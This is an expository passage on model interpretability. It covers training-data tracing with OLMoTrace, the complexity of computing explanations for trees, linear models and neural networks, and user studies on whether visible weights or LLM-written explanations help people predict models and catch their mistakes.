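Influence functions need too much computation for trillions of training tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, therefore search for matching text instead. Their tool works with OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data. It uses infini-gram's index and follows these steps:

1. Find the passages in OLMo's response that occur word for word in its 4.6 trillion training tokens, and discard any that are part of a longer match.
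2. Multiply the frequencies of the tokens in each passage and keep the passages with the lowest results. The tool keeps about one passage for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages and rank the documents by how well their words match the prompt and response.

The second step favours unusual wording over length. If three tokens each make up one in 10,000 tokens of the training text, the product of their frequencies is one in a trillion. The product for five tokens that each make up one in 50 is about one in 300 million, so the shorter passage ranks higher. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response of 458 tokens.

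In one example, OLMo solved a competition problem and correctly calculated that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The same calculation appears in its training data. OLMo may have memorised it, or it may have learned the formula from other examples and would have written the same line without having seen this calculation. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of a response, or even as evidence for its claims.

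A text can also influence a model without matching its output. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name split the match into short fragments that occur in many documents, so for longer pieces of code the true source no longer ranked first.

Matches may also be missing from the part of a response that most needs explaining. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's moral judgements and found that 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% were in its decisions, although this may partly be because decisions are short.

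A nearest-neighbour model calculates its output from stored examples, so those examples are causes of the output. A user could delete one, run the prediction again and see what changed. Deleting a single example may not change the prediction. After "membrane was synthesized", for example, deleting one of OLIFANT's 20 nearest neighbours would leave "by" as the most common next word. Deleting all 20 would make OLIFANT use more distant examples, which might also continue with "by". The output may not depend on any single text, but a user can find this out without training a new model.

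### What change of input would change the output

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that uses software to reject papers. An author might want to know the smallest change that would get the paper accepted. The editor might instead give a sufficient reason, a set of facts (such as having more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points) that guarantees rejection whatever else the paper contains. A third kind of explanation is a proportion, for example that the software accepts only one in 20 papers that don't cite the journal.

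Barceló and colleagues studied how the time needed to compute such explanations grows with model size. The models they studied take only yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a word is present, and their neural networks are feed-forward networks with ReLU activations.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters this output? | quick | quick | hard |
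| Do these inputs guarantee this output? | quick | quick | hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | hard | quick | very hard |
| How many of the possible cases with these inputs get this output? | quick | very hard | very hard |

"Quick" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means nobody knows a method that is quick for every model of that kind, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. The "very hard" problems would probably remain hard even if software could solve the hard ones instantly.

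The four-word film classifier shows why the smallest change is easy to find in a linear model. It gives a review that contains only "wonderful" and "funny" a score of 3.5. The possible changes, in order of their effect on the score, are:

- remove "wonderful": −2.1
- add "dull": −1.7
- remove "funny": −1.3
- add "slow": −0.9

The largest change leaves a score of 1.4, which is still positive. The two largest changes together give −0.3, so the smallest set of changes that makes the label negative is to remove "wonderful" and add "dull". The same method works with 50,000 words, because a computer can sort 50,000 numbers in a fraction of a second.

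Similarly, for a decision tree, software can check each leaf that gives the other output and count the tests on its path that the input fails. The lowest count is the answer. For a tree with a million leaves and 20 tests on each path, this takes at most 20 million comparisons.

In a neural network, the effect of one change can depend on all the others, so sorting the changes by their individual effects doesn't work. There are 200 ways to delete one word from a 200-word text, but about 2.5 billion ways to delete five. Barceló and colleagues prove that a method that was quick for every network would also quickly solve a well-known hard problem about graphs. Their proofs don't cover transformers, but transformers contain similar networks and are unlikely to be easier.

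Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that these results are about the worst case, and they don't claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability. A person can still delete words from a transformer's input until the output changes. This correctly shows what was enough to change the output, but the person may have missed a smaller change that would also have done so.

### Where the advantage disappears

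*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), a study of decision trees and rule lists, questions the assumption that such models are easy to explain because nothing in them is hidden. The table already gives two exceptions, since finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard for trees and counting cases exactly is very hard for linear models. Linear models keep a partial advantage in counting because software can quickly approximate the count well, which is probably impossible for neural networks in general.

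Combining transparent models can remove much of their advantage in explainability. Bassan and colleagues prove that all the kinds of explanation they studied become intractable for a system of just two linear models. One reason is that a single ranking of changes is no longer enough, because the change that most affects one model may hardly affect the other. Several kinds of explanation remain quick to compute for a small number of decision trees but become intractable for many trees, even if each is tiny.

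The same difficulty affects Tsetlin machines, which combine the votes of hundreds or thousands of clauses. Suppose no clause against a class matches, so the machine chooses that class whenever at least one clause for it does. To find out whether a few words guarantee that output, someone has to check that at least one clause for the class matches under every possible combination of the other words. This is a standard hard problem with no known general shortcut, even though each clause's vote is easy to read.

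Nearest-neighbour models have a similar weakness. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) argues that although the stored examples determine the output, a user may learn little from them when they have hundreds or thousands of features. In one case, a classifier labelled an image as a handwritten 4 because the most similar stored image was a 4. The more informative explanation was that changing 13 of the image's 784 pixels would change the label to 9.

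Finding the smallest such change is hard when distance is the number of features that differ, but quick when it is straight-line distance and the number of neighbours is fixed. Even for the hard problems, existing software found explanations in under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples.

OLIFANT avoids the difficulty because its only features are the last four tokens, though this short context also makes it a weak language model. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 201,000 ways to replace one of the four. Trying them all would take less than half an hour at 118 predictions per second, the speed of TRIBL2 after training on 100 million tokens.

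### How the model will behave on new kinds of input

Some predictions about a transparent model hold for every input, however large the model is. Reordering the words in a text will never change the label a bag-of-words classifier gives it. OLIFANT predicts each token from only the four tokens before it, so earlier words never affect the prediction. We can know both facts without inspecting the trained model. A transformer offers few guarantees of this kind, because attention lets it use words from anywhere in its context. However, most of these guarantees describe what the simpler models can't do.

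Other general questions require a calculation. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) examines which inputs are enough to determine a model's output in every possible case. Inputs outside the smallest such set never affect the output. A bank could calculate this set to check that its model never depends on an applicant's sex.

Finding this set is quick for decision trees. For linear models it is hard, in the same complexity class as for neural networks, so linear models have no advantage over neural networks by this measure. A feature with zero weight never matters, but one with a nonzero weight may not matter either.

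Suppose a classifier has a bias of −2 and weights of +4, −4 and +8 for three words. The possible scores are −6, −2, 2, 6 and 10. A fourth word with a weight of +1 can never change the label, because none of the negative scores is close enough to zero. If the bias were −0.5, one possible score would be −0.5, and the fourth word would make it positive. With three other words, there are only eight combinations to check. With 50,000, a person would have to find out whether any of 2^50,000 combinations gives a negative score close enough to zero.

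For a decision tree, finding the smallest set of input features that explains a single output is hard, while finding the smallest set that explains all outputs is quick. A single output can have an enormous number of minimal explanations, and the software has to find the shortest. Only one minimal set explains all outputs, and it contains every feature that makes a difference in at least one case.

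Even exact answers to such questions may reveal little about how a model handles real text. Counting the word combinations that produce a given output treats every combination as equally likely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the average combination would contain 25,000 different words, far more than a real film review. An owner who wants to know how a classifier will handle reviews from another country will learn more by testing it on some of them, which works just as well for a transformer.

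Inspecting a model can still suggest what to test. For example, OpenAI's researchers used a circuit to predict their sparse transformer's mistakes with brackets. But explaining that circuit took about a day, while anyone can look up the weight on "wonderful" in a second.

### Rewriting a network as a decision tree

Many explanations of decision trees are quick to compute, so turning a neural network into a tree might be useful. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feed-forward ReLU network can be converted exactly.

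With ReLU, each hidden unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its input unchanged. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) explains that once we know which units are on, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The decision tree tests whether each unit is on, and each leaf contains the resulting formula.

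A small network can illustrate the conversion. Let f be 1 if a review contains "funny" and 0 if it doesn't, and let n be the same for "not". The network has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(f − n)

h₂ = ReLU(f + n − 1)

score = 2h₁ − 3h₂

The tree first tests whether f − n is above zero, then whether f + n − 1 is. Both can't be true when f and n are 0 or 1, so three cases remain:

| First test | Second test | Words in the review | Score |
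|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | "funny" without "not" | +2 |
| no | yes | "funny" and "not" | −3 |
| no | no | no "funny" | 0 |

This tree is easier to read than the formulas, and it shows that the network reverses the meaning of "funny" when "not" is present.

The benefit disappears in larger networks. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) describes a conversion of this kind and notes that the tree grows exponentially with the network, although the conversion can omit branches whose tests contradict each other. Each additional unit can double the number of leaves, so ten units can produce 1,024 leaves and 300 can produce about 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* acknowledges that even finding and storing all the leaves is a challenge.

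A single path through the tree is no easier to read than the network. Each test in an ordinary decision tree checks whether one word occurs, but each test in the converted tree compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold. With 50,000 words and 300 units, one path could contain 15 million weights. Following that path repeats the network's calculation in a different form, and the weighted sums are no more meaningful than the hidden units they came from.

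Converting a network into a tree also doesn't make hard explanations quick to compute. The methods for explaining trees run in polynomial time in the tree's size, but the tree is exponentially larger than the network. These methods also rely on each test in the tree checking only one input.

This exposes a weakness in the complexity results, which compare models of similar size rather than similar ability. Suppose a model has to determine whether an odd number of 20 particular words occur in a text. An ordinary decision tree needs more than a million leaves, because every path has to test all 20 words, while a network can do it with about 20 hidden units. A tree is easier to explain than a network of similar size, but it may need to be so much larger that it loses this advantage. The commenters on Wentworth's post made the same argument about probabilistic models.

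*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses the equivalence in the opposite direction. Lee and Jaakkola train a special kind of network in which M units represent a tree with 2^M leaves, because the tree is much more compact to store and train in this form. Their method predicted the properties of molecules better than other methods of training such trees.

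The conversion doesn't work in this form for transformers, because attention multiplies vectors by proportions that depend on the text. Knowing which hidden units are on therefore doesn't reduce a transformer to a weighted sum of its inputs.

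## Whether transparent models help people understand and correct them

An explanation can describe a model's calculation exactly and still not help the person reading it. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving people a task, showing some or all of them an explanation, and measuring how much better they do with it.

### How researchers measure understanding

In some experiments, people predict the model's output. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and guesses the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and its output, then guesses the output for an altered version of the input. Mayne and colleagues used counterfactual simulation with language models, rather than people, as the predictors.

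Other experiments test whether people notice a model's mistakes, or whether an explanation helps them make better decisions than the output alone. Researchers have to measure responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately, because a person who accepts every output will agree with all the correct ones and catch none of the errors.

### Apartment prices in New York

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested transparency by varying how models were presented while keeping their predictions the same. They recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments and registered their main hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model.

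The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Others had a model with eight inputs: those two plus the number of bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and distances to the subway and a school. About half of each group could see the model's weights, while the rest saw only its predictions. The remaining participants had no model.

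Every participant could see all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prices for typical apartments. After ten practice apartments, for each of twelve more, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

People who could see the two-input model's weights were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. Those who could see all eight weights were the worst, in an analysis the researchers hadn't planned. Eight weights are few enough to work through by hand, but apparently too many for most people to use in practice.

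Being able to predict the model didn't lead to better decisions. On typical apartments, people with the small visible model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the large hidden one. Both groups would have done better, on average, to accept the model's price.

The last two apartments were unusual. One had three bathrooms but only one bedroom in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. People who could see the weights could have spotted the problem, yet they corrected the inflated price less than people who couldn't see them.

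The second experiment repeated the first with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, and the results were much the same. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that a model existed. The researchers measured how far each person then moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is the person's first estimate, u₂ the final one and m the model's prediction. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The small visible model and the large hidden one had about the same influence by this measure. This time, seeing the weights made people neither better nor worse at correcting the large mistakes.

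The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested whether the weights had distracted participants from the apartment itself. Half the participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who could see the weights again corrected the model less than people who could not, but there was no significant difference among those who saw the warning.

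Distraction seems the best explanation for the difference. In the first two experiments, people with visible weights may instead have stayed close to the model's inflated price because they had just written it down as their guess. But the difference remained in the fourth experiment, which left out that step.

Visible weights didn't help people catch the large mistakes in any of the four experiments. This is a problem for Rudin's argument, because people could see the bathroom weight and still didn't correct for it, and it is the same kind of fault as the asthma term in the pneumonia model.

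### Spotting fake hotel reviews

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) compared explanations from a transparent model and a transformer on text. They used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half genuine and half by paid writers who had only imagined a stay. A linear support vector machine classified 86.3% of the test reviews correctly, and BERT classified 90.9% correctly. People were right only about 60% of the time, even after a short tutorial based on the linear model.

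In one comparison, 480 people judged reviews in which software had highlighted the ten most important words. The software chose the words using a linear model's weights, LIME applied to BERT, or BERT's attention. People did best with the linear model's words, even though that model was less accurate than BERT, and worst with the words chosen by attention. This was true whether or not they had taken a tutorial first.

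The comparison with attention isn't quite fair. Highlights from the linear model and LIME used red for words that suggested a fake review and green for words that suggested a genuine one. Attention weights don't show which of the two a word suggests, so their highlights used only one colour. In a separate experiment, one-colour highlights from the linear model gave no significant benefit either. The comparison with LIME is better evidence for the transparent model, because both sets of highlights used two colours.

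Even so, the improvement may not have come from understanding. In one fake review, seven of the ten highlighted words were red, so a person could have got the right answer by counting colours. Telling people the model's predicted label as well didn't significantly improve their accuracy, which suggests that the colours had already revealed much of that information. The best groups, who were right about 70% of the time, would have done better by always accepting the linear model's label.

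In interviews with 16 students, all 12 who had studied example reviews were confused about why particular words counted as signs of a fake, which the highlighting didn't explain. The linear model gives "Chicago" a weight that points towards a fake. This weight describes the model's calculation exactly, but it doesn't explain why the word suggests a fake. The likely reason is that people who imagine a stay mention the city, while real guests mention specific places. A person who knows this can apply the same reasoning to a review that names no city, or discount "Chicago" in a review that compares hotels in two cities.

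### Predicting a neural network's output

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked whether explanations help people predict a model's behavior. They collected 2,166 predictions, mostly from undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film reviews, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

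Participants made predictions without explanations, then made them again after seeing explanations. In the forward test, the explanations covered different examples from the ones participants had to predict, so they couldn't reveal the answers. Hase and Bansal also included equal numbers of the networks' right and wrong outputs, so that people couldn't succeed just by knowing the correct label.

They tested LIME and four other kinds of explanation. Anchor finds a few words or facts that nearly guarantee the output. A prototype explanation shows a similar training example, and a decision-boundary explanation shows a series of edits that changes the output. The fifth kind combines the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the margin of error.

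| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on the income records produced a clear improvement. The margins of error are wide enough that the experiment could have missed a gain of several points in accuracy on film reviews.

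One failure shows why text is difficult. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" changed its output to negative. LIME had given all three original words tiny weights, so nobody could have predicted the change from its explanation. Only 7 of 13 predictions were correct.

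This experiment didn't include a transparent model. A person with access to a linear classifier could have answered the same question by looking up the weights of six words. But the apartment experiments suggest that people often don't do the arithmetic even when they can.

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. In Lai and colleagues' first experiment, about 74% of the participants who took a tutorial called it useful, although it had improved their accuracy only slightly. These results are a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on ratings, including the studies of concept-bottleneck classifiers.

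### Explanations written by language models

A written explanation is easier to read than a list of weights, but it can make people too confident. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Others contained a plausible detail that led people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

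*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. High-school graduates judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from India's engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most participants to solve. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

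| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The table only partly supports this. Seeing the full reasoning made people accept more right answers but no more wrong ones. Seeing a one-sided argument made them accept more wrong answers, but only by about four judgements in a hundred, which could easily be chance. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but the groups were so small that this difference is uncertain too.

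People also preferred the explanations that were least related to how the model reached its answer. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, helped them understand how the AI got its answer, compared with 56.5% for the actual reasoning. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, although only half of all the answers were correct.

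Other experiments give stronger evidence of misplaced trust. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and others in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions without making their decisions meaningfully more accurate. The paper also cites a 2022 meta-analysis in which explanations based on features or rules often didn't improve decisions more than the prediction alone, so the problem isn't limited to explanations in fluent prose.

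*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) inserted errors into chains of reasoning and found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that language models state false claims as fluently and confidently as true ones, and this tone may add to the problem.

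Written explanations can also help people judge a model's predictions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. When they saw only its predictions, they answered correctly 62.5% of the time when the model was right and 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With explanations written by a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the model's 60%.

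The two exams may differ in how easily people could check the explanations. An LSAT question usually contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an argument with the text. The participants who judged physics and chemistry answers mostly lacked the knowledge to check the explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes supporting research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

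This may also be why the apartment model's weights helped so little. They made it easy to check how the model calculated a price, but not whether the apartment was worth that much.

### Auditing and repairing a model

Most of these participants were students or online workers making a series of quick judgements. Lai and colleagues planned for sessions of about half an hour, and Palod and colleagues for about 20 minutes. An expert who audits a model for weeks can sort the weights, examine the training data and test suspicious cases. She is looking for faults that affect many people rather than deciding about one apartment. She might also be distracted by too many numbers or persuaded by a fluent explanation, but these experiments can't show how often. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that data scientists and specialists might behave differently from their participants.

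People who value transparency mainly for auditing can therefore accept all these results. Their best example comes from the apartment study itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the unusual apartments by looking at the model's weights, which showed that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say this kind of analysis would have been harder with a black box. They add that policymakers may also insist on transparency to make sure that a model used in court doesn't depend on race or a proxy for it.

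A fault found in an audit also needs fixing only once. A developer could add an input for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, retrain the model and test it on past sales, so that buyers wouldn't each have to notice the problem themselves. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how often a person's comment on a faulty step in a language model's reasoning leads the model to a correct answer, but such a comment doesn't change the model's weights, so the mistake may return in the next conversation.

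Auditors can still misread a transparent model. The eight-input apartment model had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, as if an extra room made an apartment cheaper. The weight allowed for the overlap between total rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. An auditor who took it for a mistake and set it to zero could make the predictions worse. In a model with 50,000 weights, auditors would also need software to choose which ones to examine, and could miss a fault that involved many small weights.

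Experts can spend weeks on a transformer too, and Anthropic's researchers have found hidden flaws that way. In a fair test, the organisers would plant the same faults in a linear model and a transformer trained for the same task, then give similar teams the same amount of time with each model. They would count how many faults each team found and how many it repaired without causing new ones.

A model's auditors and its daily users don't need to see the same things. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the weights until a user asks for them, warning users about unusual cases and having them make their own estimate first. A bank could show its auditors every weight in a lending model and warn its loan officers when an application is unlike those the model was trained on.
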